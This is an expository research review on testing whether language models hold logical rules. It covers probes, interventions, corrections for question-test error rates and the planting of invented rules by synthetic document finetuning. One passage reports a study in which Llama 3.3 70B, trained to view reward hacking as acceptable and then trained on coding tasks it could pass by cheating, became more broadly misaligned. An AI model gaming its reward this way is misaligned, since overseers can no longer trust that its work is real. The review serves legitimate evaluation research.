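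*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* accepts the need for controls but criticises this design. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has one label. The best possible solution is then pure memorisation, which makes the task quite unlike real language. (*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proposes its own control functions instead.)

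Another kind of control targets a particular shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states, copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning, would help it recover an answer. States from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes with the real labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes beat their controls. For rules, the obvious shortcuts are the topic and the first word, so the evaluator can shuffle the labels within each combination of the two.

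### A rule that a model follows but seldom lists

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) compared behaviour, self-description and internal probes on one set of rules. He trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned by imitating recipes for 900 dishes in which he had replaced those ingredients. Another was rewarded more highly the more banned ingredients it left out. He then tested the models on 100 new dishes.

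| Test | Before training | Trained by imitation | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own ingredient list omits all five | 4% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Banned ingredients that the model lists as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Its list for a professional chef includes at least one of the five | 93% | 35.7% | 13.7% |

The trained models followed the rules about 90 per cent of the time but almost never listed them. Training seems to have suppressed the words themselves, since the models also stopped naming these ingredients when asked what a chef would use (last row). A model that rarely produces the word "garlic" cannot easily list garlic as something it avoids.

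Agarwal tried to fix this by adding 20 training examples that named all five ingredients. The model still listed only 0.16 of them on average, and its compliance fell to 78 per cent. He also tried rewarding a model for leaving the ingredients out of its own recipes and including them in a chef's, but it went back to using them nearly everywhere.

A more leading question produced more answers, but they were no more reliable. When told "You have been trained to avoid certain ingredients" and asked which ones, even the model without this training named at least one of the five as avoided in 65 per cent of its replies. An evaluator who relied on that question would have wrongly concluded that this model followed the rule.

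Agarwal probed the activations of the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything, to predict which of the five ingredients the recipe would omit. He tested linear probes and small neural networks at four of the model's 32 layers. The most accurate, a neural network at layer 24, was right 83.8 per cent of the time.

A predictor that uses only how often recipes omit each ingredient scores 77.4 per cent, 6.4 points below the probe. Always guessing the more common outcome overall scores 65.0 per cent, but that baseline does not account for some ingredients being much more common than others. At layer 8, both probes only reproduced the base rates, and the linear probe at the final layer scored 68.4 per cent, well below the 77.4 per cent baseline. Asking the model which ingredients it would personally use predicted its recipes better than any probe did, at 87.8 per cent.

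Even the 6.4-point gain may be unrelated to the trained rules. It came from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies most between cuisines. A probe that recognised a dish as Scandinavian could predict the absence of soy sauce without detecting any ban. Agarwal acknowledges this and suggests repeating the experiment with a rule whose relevance a program can check, such as a ban on an outdated function in computer code.

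The base rates are also puzzling. The recipes behind the probe's labels omitted garlic only 19 per cent of the time, so at most 19 per cent of them can have omitted all five ingredients. Both models in the table omitted all five about 90 per cent of the time. The paper attributes the labels only to "the model's actual generations", but a model complying at that rate can't have produced them. The probing result may therefore reflect how well activations predict the ingredients in ordinary recipes, with the ban having little or no effect.

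The experiment used rules of behaviour, like the policies in Mittal's audit, rather than factual constraints, so including garlic in a recipe contradicts no belief about the world. It is a useful warning about baselines and leading questions, but not evidence about how a model stores the fact that no amphibian is a fish.

### Objections to reading beliefs from activations

In 2023 the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann published the best-known objections to this use of probes. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises them. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt two earlier kinds of truth probe and tested them on negated sentences. A probe that had learned truth should classify "the earth doesn't orbit the sun" as false, but the probes did badly, even when their training data included negated sentences. They had apparently learned a feature that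 correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences. This is a problem for testing constraints, because rules such as "no bird is a fish" are negative.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) credits Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler with finding that models represent truth along two dimensions, one of which depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences mixes up the two dimensions, but a probe trained on both kinds of sentence can separate them. The trouble probes had with negation was therefore at least partly due to how people had trained them.

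The same work also found that in small models, the more facts a model was unable to produce, the further a single truth direction fell behind a full linear probe. Reading the activations along a single direction is therefore least complete in areas the model knows poorly, which is where an evaluator most needs to tell ignorance from contradiction.

Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that truth coincides with too many other properties. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear, and most such statements are also widely believed and common in textbooks. A probe might detect one of these other properties instead of truth and still pass every test. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its probes may detect features that merely correlate with truth, and it cannot rule out an effect of sentence length.

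Popular falsehoods help show whether a probe tracks truth or popularity. "No mammal lays eggs" is false because of the platypus and the echidnas, but many people would accept it. If a probe classifies this rule as true and the model correctly rejects it when asked, the probe may be tracking what people commonly say. If the model also accepts the rule, the probe could be detecting the model's own mistaken belief.

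One family of methods avoids labels altogether. *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), by Burns and colleagues, looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to 1. For each pair, it minimises this penalty:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The second term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. Levinstein and Herrmann object that coherence of this kind cannot single out truth, because the probabilities of any property and its opposite add up to 1, including "true and commonly believed" and "false or not commonly believed". The outputs also aren't degrees of belief, because the second term favors extreme values. If a model gave a statement a probability of 0.6, outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 would incur a penalty of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would incur only 0.0001.

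Such a probe also can't fairly measure how consistent the model is, because its training rewards it for making a statement and its negation look consistent.

Models may still have beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann do not claim otherwise. They argue that keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text, much as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. They consider it mostly an empirical question whether models do this. Schouten and colleagues accept that a model's own beliefs are hard to separate from common ones, and they consider their results useful regardless of whose beliefs the probes detect. That is reasonable for studying how a model handles context, but showing that a model contradicts itself also requires showing that the rule is the model's own.

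### When the probe disagrees with the answers

Early studies often found that probes were more accurate than a model's answers, and some researchers concluded that models know more than they say. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this gap in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4 per cent of the time, while a probe of its final layer was right 71.0 per cent of the time. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the figures were 61.8 and 62.5 per cent.

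The comparison was uneven because the probes were trained on many labelled examples and the models were not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers beat the probe's on two of the three datasets. Most disagreements arose where either the probe or the model had low confidence. Cases where the probe was right and the model wrong, both with high confidence, were rare except on CREAK. The researchers attribute most of the gap to the probes' better-calibrated probabilities and to different routes through the model that succeed on different questions. Combining the probe's probability with the model's own did better than the probe alone in four of six cases.

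Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, repeated the comparison with 12 newer models of 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. They used 50 labelled questions to find a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers, and evaluated each model on three tests of knowledge. In all 36 cases, the direction was 3.4 to 26.0 points less accurate than the best way of reading the model's own lettered answers.

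TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, was the exception. The direction beat the answers in 11 of the 12 models, once by 41.3 points, but the advantage disappeared in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the direction mostly picks up the truth of the answer text, and that larger models' answers come to match it. If that trend continues, a probe of a large model will seldom reveal knowledge that a well-worded question does not. A conflicting probe result alone is not a good enough reason to overrule the model's answer about a constraint.

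### From a true rule to a rule that governs answers

Even if a probe passes all these controls and classifies "no bird is a fish" as true, the rule may not govern the model's answers about swallows. The probe read the activations while the model was processing the rule, but a question about whether a swallow is a fish doesn't state the rule. Probes can detect information that the model doesn't use to produce an answer, so the model might represent the rule as true but answer from stored facts about swallows.

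A model may also answer correctly because of resemblance. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, studied whether models extend a new property from a broad category to a narrower one, such as from birds to sparrows. Models did this more readily when the narrower category both belonged to the broader one and closely resembled it. A swallow is a fairly typical bird, so a correct answer about swallows could depend largely on similarity. Penguins are a harder test of the rule because they swim and don't fly.

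An *intervention* goes further than a probe. The researcher changes the activations while the model is running and checks what happens downstream. If changing what the model represents about one statement changes what it concludes about another, the two are causally linked. Schouten and colleagues tried this with sets of statements such as these:

- New York is in the northern hemisphere.
- December is during the winter in New York.
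- The shortest period of daylight in New York is in December.

The prompt described the first two statements as correct. In seven layers of Llama 2 13B, the researchers shifted the activations of the word "correct" and the full stop after it along the direction from "true" to "false". The shift was as large as the distance between the average true statement and the average false one. They then used the same direction to measure how true the last statement was in the model's representation.

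As expected, conclusions that followed from the premises became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and conclusions that contradicted the premises became more probable. Schouten and colleagues conclude that these directions are one of the causes of the model's inferences from context. The effect is modest, though, and they measured it with the probe rather than in the model's answers. In earlier work that Schouten and colleagues describe, Marks and Tegmark did change a model's answers, making it more likely to call a false statement true.

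Logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, gave the most accurate probes in the main tests on the smaller Llama 2 model. But in the intervention, its direction had less effect than the difference between averages. So the direction that best predicts truth is not necessarily the one the model relies on most.

Irrelevant text also changed the probes' outputs. One probe, trained without premises, gave conclusions an average probability of 0.50 when they appeared alone, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting premises. But unrelated premises moved its output about 90 per cent as much as relevant ones. Including relevant premises in the training data reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

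An intervention on a constraint therefore needs controls like those in a use test. An evaluator could tell the model that a dax, an invented animal, is a bird and then shift the model's activations on that sentence towards "false". If the model uses the rule about birds and fish, it should become more willing to say that a dax is a fish. The change should be smaller for "a dax is a predator", which the rule doesn't affect. Shifts of the same size in random directions would show how much any disturbance changes the answers.

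Such a result would link the two beliefs but would not locate the rule itself. Schouten and colleagues propose future work on a different kind of probe, trained to detect whether the model represents a particular relation between two sentences, such as contradiction. With separate readings for the premise, the conclusion and the relation, an evaluator could distinguish a model that doubts the premise from one that does not represent the relation.

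### Attention, impossibility and conditional beliefs

Some studies come closer to factual constraints, although none of them tests whether a model holds a particular rule. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) uses "constraint" to mean a condition that an answer must meet. A request for a word that starts with "e" and ends with "t" contains two constraints. The paper's method, SAT Probe, reads *attention*, the mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. A linear classifier uses the final token's attention to the words expressing a constraint to predict whether the answer will meet it.

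"Attention Satisfies" tested all three sizes of Llama 2 on more than 40,000 prompts. The models tended to answer wrongly when they paid little attention to a condition in the prompt. SAT Probe, which uses this attention to predict errors, did about as well as the model's own confidence, and combining the two usually worked best. SAT Probe can also show which of several conditions the model is likely to miss, which a single confidence score can't. But attention was also higher for better-known people and things, so low attention may partly mean that the model knew little about the subject, and it would be risky to treat it as a sign that the model overlooked a condition it understood.

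Exclusivity rules imply that some statements are impossible, and a model might represent impossibility separately from falsehood. "This swallow is in Madrid" may be false today and true tomorrow, but no bird could be a fish. An exploratory experiment from August 2026 looked for this difference in Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. The main set covered 15 topics, each with one true, one false, one improbable, one nonsensical and one impossible statement.

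In its answers, the model called 12 of the 15 ordinary false statements contradictions. The difference between false and impossible statements was clearer in its activations. A truth probe separated impossible statements from true ones well, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.20 at separating impossible statements from false ones. A probe trained to detect impossibility scored 1.00 at separating impossible from false statements, on topics held out of its training. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, so the model did not represent impossible statements simply as very false ones.

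This suggests a further test for constraints. If a model holds "no bird is a fish" as a strict rule, its activations for "this bird is a fish" should represent the sentence as impossible, not just false. However, the impossibility direction partly overlapped with the one for nonsense, and that sentence is odd as well as impossible, so the test could confuse the two. The result comes from one small model and 15 topics, so it is at best a promising lead.

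Dies and colleagues tried to estimate a model's conditional beliefs directly. They ran sentences of the form "Given x, P" through 12 models and trained a probe to classify each whole sentence as true, false or neither. The results give the stability score mentioned earlier, which they call *graded belief stability*:

stability of P = number of statements x for which P stays above the belief threshold ÷ number of statements x tested

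The statements x are all the other statements on the same subject that the model does not disbelieve. For instance, if the model does not disbelieve "Oslo is in Sweden", that statement may weaken its belief that Oslo is in Norway. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

The researchers also checked whether the probabilities of P, x and "given x, P" could all belong to one coherent set of beliefs. In the three-valued logic they use, for example, "given x, P" can be true only if P is true, so it cannot be more probable than P. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21 per cent of the pairs met all the conditions exactly. The median adjustment needed to make the probabilities coherent was 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for definitions. Gaps this small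 could come from errors in the probes as easily as from incoherence in the models. Dies and colleagues describe the probabilities as estimates based on the model's representations, not direct observations of its degrees of belief.

Their conditional probe also cannot show that a model holds a rule linking x and P. Its training labels depended only on whether each part was true, false or neither, so "Given Surat is in India, Oslo is in Norway" counts as true even though the two facts are unrelated. To test for a constraint, an evaluator would have to compare linked statements with unlinked ones. If the model holds the constraint, "An olm is a fish" should lose more support after "given an olm is an amphibian" than after "given an olm lives in caves".

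Less stable beliefs usually changed more when a user challenged them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked beliefs similarly but raised most scores towards 1. Comparing the stability of two beliefs measured in the same way is therefore safer than interpreting a single score, and a low score by itself is not evidence that the model contradicts itself.

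## Combining the tests and reporting the result

An evaluator may now have three results for each constraint, from a question test, a use test and an internal probe. Research on similar tests suggests that these results will often disagree, which would make it harder to separate contradictions from gaps in the model's knowledge.

### How far tests of knowledge disagree

*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for judging whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question.

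| Method | When it judges that the model does not know |
|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability of the model's answer is below a threshold |
| Stated confidence | The confidence that the model reports is below a threshold |
| Internal probe | A classifier trained on the model's activations predicts it |
| Self-check | The model sees its own answer and calls it wrong |
| More information | The model says it needs more information |
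| None of the above | The model picks an added "none of the above" option |

The tests covered models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using academic questions (MMLU) and common-sense questions (HellaSwag). In the worst cases, two methods agreed on only 7 per cent of the questions, even with the same model and prompt. One such pair was stated confidence and "none of the above", used with Mistral-7B on HellaSwag. On MMLU, the same pair agreed on 54 per cent.

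Two coin tosses would agree half the time, so random error can't explain agreement of only 7 per cent. Zhao and colleagues point to the very different rates at which the methods reject questions, with one classifying nearly all of them as known and another classifying nearly all as unknown. The thresholds are part of the reason, because the usual procedure for choosing them sometimes gave 0.98, which rejects almost every answer, or 0.01, which accepts almost every answer.

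The methods were also unstable when the prompt changed slightly. The researchers measured how much the questions judged "known" overlapped before and after the change, did the same for "unknown", and combined the two into a score from 0 to 1. On MMLU, shuffling the answer options gave scores of 0.27 to 0.79 for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Adding one simple worked example gave scores as low as 0.04, for the method that asks Mistral whether it needs more information. The example contained the reply "No", which Mistral seems to have copied.

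Summary scores can hide changes in which gaps a method finds. The self-check method's F1 score for finding gaps in Mistral's knowledge stayed at 0.50 when the researchers added spaces or typos, or shuffled the options. But the gaps it found before and after shuffling had an overlap score of only 0.46, so it was often finding different gaps.

Zhao and colleagues blame the methods rather than the models, which seems only partly right. Mistral changed its answer to between 27 and 47 per cent of the questions that a method had judged known both before and after the shuffle. The models tested were also small or older, and frontier models are probably steadier. Still, larger Llama models did not reliably give more consistent results, and a badly chosen threshold is a problem at any size.

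Some disagreements are not errors. *The Future of Facts* found that recall and recognition of a fact emerge at different points in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning models allowed to think before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not state directly. A model may therefore pass a question test with reasoning turned on and fail it with reasoning turned off, so the evaluator should use the same reasoning setting for the question test as for the answers under study.

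Any rate that depends on which rules the model "knows" also depends on how that knowledge is tested. Suppose a model violates 260 of 1,000 applicable constraints, so τ is 26 per cent. It endorses 820 of them in a question test and violates 130 of those, or 15.9 per cent. A stricter test, which requires the model to state each rule unprompted, might pass only 300 constraints, of which the model violates 15, or 5 per cent. The "inconsistency rate" is about two thirds lower under the stricter test, even though the model's answers are the same.

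### Correcting for errors in the question test

If the evaluator knows how often the question test goes wrong, simple algebra can correct the count. Suppose that it accepts 95 per cent of the constraints the model holds and 30 per cent of those it doesn't hold. If the model holds H of the 1,000 constraints, the number it endorses should be:

0.95H + 0.30(1,000 − H) = 820

This simplifies to 0.65H = 820 − 300, so H is 800. The 820 endorsed constraints should then consist of 760 that the model holds (95 per cent of 800) and 60 that it doesn't (30 per cent of 200). The other 180 should consist of 40 that it holds and 140 that it doesn't.

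Now let a be the violation rate for held constraints and b the rate for the rest. The model violates 130 constraints in each group, so:

- Endorsed: 760a + 60b = 130
- Not endorsed: 40a + 140b = 130

The solution is a = 0.10 and b = 0.90.

| | Held | Not held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 760, of which 76 violated | 60, of which 54 violated | 820, of which 130 violated |
| Not endorsed | 40, of which 4 violated | 140, of which 126 violated | 180, of which 130 violated |
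| Total | 800, of which 80 violated | 200, of which 180 violated | 1,000, of which 260 violated |

On these figures, 80 of the 260 violations are internal inconsistencies. Counting every violation of an endorsed constraint would have given 130, because that count includes 54 violations of constraints the model endorsed but did not hold and omits four violations of constraints it held but rejected. These 80 are 8 per cent of all applicable constraints, 10 per cent of the held ones and 31 per cent of all violations, so any reported percentage needs its denominator.

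The first step is a standard correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. An evaluator can also apply it directly to the violations:

internal violations = (130 − 0.30 × 260) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 80

This version gives the same answer and makes it easier to see what happens when one of the error rates is wrong.

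### How a lean towards "yes" breaks the correction

The calculation assumes that the question test is as likely to err on a constraint the model violates as on one it satisfies. This must be true separately for the constraints the model holds and for those it lacks.

A tendency to say "yes" can easily break this assumption, especially if it is stronger on unfamiliar topics. Suppose a model with this tendency has never learned that no amphibian is a fish. If it says "yes" to both "Is an olm an amphibian?" and "Is an olm a fish?", it violates the constraint. If the same tendency makes it say "yes" to "Is it true that no amphibian is a fish?", it also appears to hold the constraint.

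Here is an invented case in which the model holds none of 200 exclusivity rules:

| Topics | Rules | Endorsed | Violated | Endorsed and violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, strong lean towards "yes" | 100 | 50 | 90 | 45 |
| Familiar, weak lean towards "yes" | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 100 | 46 |

The question test accepts 30 per cent of these rules overall, as in the main example, but 46 per cent of the violated ones. The formula therefore gives (46 − 0.30 × 100) ÷ 0.65, or about 25 internal violations, when the true number is zero. It also implies that the model holds about −25 of the rules it satisfies, which is impossible, so the evaluator would notice the error. In a larger set with many held rules, the error would not produce such an obvious sign.

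The main example is just as sensitive. The table shows how many of its 260 violations would be internal if the question test accepted a different share of the violated rules that the model lacks, while the 95 per cent stayed the same.

| Share accepted | Internal violations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 122 |
| 20% | 104 |
| 30% | 80 |
| 40% | 47 |
| 50% | 0 |

If the question is worded so that "yes" rejects the rule, a tendency to answer "yes" makes the estimate too low instead of too high. Pairing each rule with a tempting false one reduces this problem. The evaluator should also measure the test's error rates separately for implications and exclusivity rules, and for familiar and unfamiliar topics. If these groups are large enough, it is better to correct each one separately and add up the results.

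### How precise the corrected figure is

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for chance variation in both the main test and the measured error rates. If the 95 and 30 per cent came from 100 rules known to be held and 100 known not to be held, the 95 per cent confidence interval for internal violations in the main example would run from 42 to 113. With 1,000 rules of each kind, it would run from 54 to 105. The extra calibration rules narrow the interval, but it stays wide because there are only 260 violations.

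Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat violations as independent, and one wrong answer about an olm can violate several constraints at once. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a study of reviews of scientific papers. It repeatedly draws whole papers at random instead of single pairs of comments, and each time it redraws the error rates and recalculates the corrected figure. An evaluator can do the same with whole animals, keeping all the constraints about olms together.

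A poor question test makes the correction nearly useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. In the main example, the denominator is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, so a change of one percentage point in the share of violated rules that the model endorses changes the estimated internal share by about 1.5 points. If the test accepted 85 per cent of the rules that the model lacks, the same change would move the estimate by ten points. In that case, the evaluator should improve the questions before applying the correction.

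### Measuring the error rates with planted rules

To find out how often the question test accepts held and unheld rules, the evaluator needs rules whose status is known. Ordinary rules won't do, since whether the model holds them is the very thing in question. One solution is to train invented rules into the model and compare them with invented rules that it has never seen:

1. **Write the rules.** They should concern invented things, such as two kinds of deep-sea worm that never share a burrow. The names should give nothing away, because a model may guess that anything ending in "-ite" is a mineral.
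2. **Split them in half.** Train one copy of the model on the first half and another copy on the second. Every rule is then taught in one copy and untaught in the other, which prevents differences in plausibility between the halves from biasing the comparison.
3. **Check that the taught rules took.** Use tasks that depend on the rule without asking about it. If the evaluator kept only rules that passed the question test, its acceptance rate would be 100 per cent by design.
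4. **Run the question test.** The share of taught rules that the model accepts estimates the 95 per cent, and the share of untaught rules estimates the 30 per cent.
5. **Test the original model too.** It has learned none of the rules, so its answers show whether the training itself made the model more willing to accept inventions.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the calibration set and the real test contain held and unheld rules in different proportions, provided that the error rates are the same in both. In the main example, their formula for choosing sample sizes gives about two and a half times as many untaught rules as taught ones, which is convenient because untaught rules need no training.

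The harder requirement is that the model respond to invented rules about worms as it does to real rules about amphibians. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the general point that a larger calibration sample narrows the interval but still relies on the assumption that calibration items behave like the target items. As a rough check, the evaluator can add familiar rules that the model almost certainly holds, such as "every sparrow is a bird". The model will probably accept these more readily than most rules it holds, so their acceptance rate is likely to overestimate the rate for held rules in general.

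### How deeply models hold planted facts

Researchers usually plant facts by *synthetic document finetuning*. They have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted, then train the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to plant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared it with putting the fact in the prompt and with editing the model's weights directly.

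*Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* tested whether a model used a planted fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, was asked to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Facts planted by training on documents generally did well on all three tests if they were plausible. A rule in the prompt is a poor substitute for a trained one, because models given a fact only in the prompt often used it but gave it up when challenged. Editing the model directly worked poorly on all the tests.

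Planted facts that contradicted basic knowledge were brittle. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. This model might pass or fail a question test depending on the wording. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to detect planted falsehoods in a smaller Llama model. The probes caught most of them, but missed every false claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of five plausible claims about earlier events. The researchers note that a probe may detect traces of the training documents rather than disbelief. The best rules for calibration are therefore plausible ones about matters on which the model has no earlier belief.

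Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a planted belief that passed the usual behavioural tests but did not have the expected effect in later training. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, applied the idea in related contexts and defended it in debate. The researchers then trained it on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. If the model had really believed cheating was acceptable, learning to cheat should not have made it behave badly elsewhere.

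The model trained on the documents became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without them. Its scores on a combined measure of misalignment ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Stating a similar idea in the prompt while a model learned to cheat did prevent the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because they had to override an existing association between cheating and misalignment. Documents that created a new association, between reward hacking and particular ethical views, worked as intended. This is another reason to plant rules about invented things, though the belief here was about what is acceptable, rather than about a fact.

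### Checking that a planted rule took

A model can recall a planted fact perfectly and still not use it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The models could state each fact, but when they had to answer immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance. They did well when they could write out their reasoning first. They could also combine the two facts without written reasoning if both had appeared in the same training document, or if one was a real fact learned in pre-training.

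If a model recalls a planted rule but fails such a task, the evaluator should not immediately conclude that the model didn't learn the rule, because the failure may come from the artificial way the model learned it. A fairer test lets the model reason in writing, or combines the planted rule with something the model already knew. More training may not close the gap between recalling a rule and using it. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports that models memorised injected facts almost perfectly within a few passes through the data, but their accuracy on questions that chained facts together never exceeded 0.61.

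Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, met the same problem. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe models that recalled planted information when asked but ignored it in later tasks. Højmark and Scheurer usually trained on about 9,600 documents totalling 20.5 million tokens, and in several experiments three passes through the data worked best. Making the documents resemble the eventual task also helped. That is sensible when the aim is to change behaviour, but it would be a mistake in calibration, because documents that resembled the question test would teach the model to pass it and make the test look more sensitive than it is.

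Planting a rule in a model can also distort the comparison with rules it was not taught. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave them an average probability of 0.008 of being real, compared with 0.343 across 25 copies that were each trained on documents about a single false fact. The copies' confidence in real things hardly changed.

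A trained copy may therefore accept far more untaught rules than the original model would. If this raised the measured acceptance rate from 30 to 50 per cent, the correction would remove all 80 internal violations in the main example. The evaluator should report the acceptance rate for untaught rules in both the original model and the trained copies, and normally use the original's rate, because the original is the model under test.

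If the developer doesn't allow outsiders to fine-tune the model, none of this is possible. The evaluator can still show how the result varies with assumed error rates, as in the earlier table, but shouldn't present any one row as the answer.

### When the tests conflict

Calibration corrects a total but doesn't show whether the model holds any particular rule. To determine that, the evaluator needs to combine the tests, and should decide how before looking at the violations. Otherwise it is too easy to prefer whichever test gives the more interesting result.

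| Question test | Use test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Held. Count its violations as internal. |
| Passes | Fails | Unclear. Try the rule on familiar cases, and count it as held if the model applies it to them. |
| Fails | Passes | Unclear. Reword the question, ask for a counterexample and repeat the use test with an invented animal. |
| Fails | Fails | Not held, as far as the tests can tell. |

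The use test must not include the answers that make up the violation. If calling an olm a fish counted as evidence that the model lacks the rule, every violation would also be evidence that the model was not contradicting itself, and internal inconsistency would become almost impossible to find. The test can include the model's answers about other animals, such as frogs and newts. A reconciliation test does use the conflicting answers, but it counts only the model's revisions to them as evidence.

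An internal probe should not settle a case alone, even if it beats its baselines. It is more useful for deciding which unclear cases to examine again. If extra checks don't settle a case, the evaluator should leave it marked unclear rather than force it into another group.

### What to report

The unclear cases are a good reason to publish a range. Suppose that in the main example the model passes the use test in 60 of the 130 violations of endorsed constraints, and in 15 of the 130 violations of the others. It then passes both tests in 60 cases and at least one in 145. Dividing both counts by the total number of applicable constraints gives a range of 6 to 14.5 per cent. The true rate could still fall outside this range, since a habit of saying "yes" could affect both tests.

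The published result could read: "The model violated 260 of 1,000 applicable constraints. It passed both tests for the constraint in 60 of these cases, and at least one test in 145. After correcting for errors in the question test, we estimate that 80 violations were internal inconsistencies (95 per cent interval: 42 to 113)."

Readers also need enough detail to check this figure:

- τ and the number of applicable constraints, separately for implications and exclusivity rules.
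- How many endorsed and unendorsed constraints the model violated and satisfied, so that others can redo the correction with different error rates.
- The acceptance rates for taught and untaught rules, how many rules they came from, and how the evaluator checked that the taught ones took.
- How often the tests agreed, separately for rules judged held and not held, and how often the question test gave the same verdict after a change of wording or order. Zhao and colleagues recommend routine reporting of such figures.
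- The model's version and reasoning setting, the exact questions, and the procedure for conflicting tests.

When a separate model does the grading, an evaluator may be able to reuse the grader's error rates for many models. In a question test, the model under test supplies the verdicts on its own rules, so an evaluator comparing models needs to calibrate the test for each model and each new version. Otherwise, a newer model could appear to contradict itself less often only because it rejects more of the rules it is asked about.
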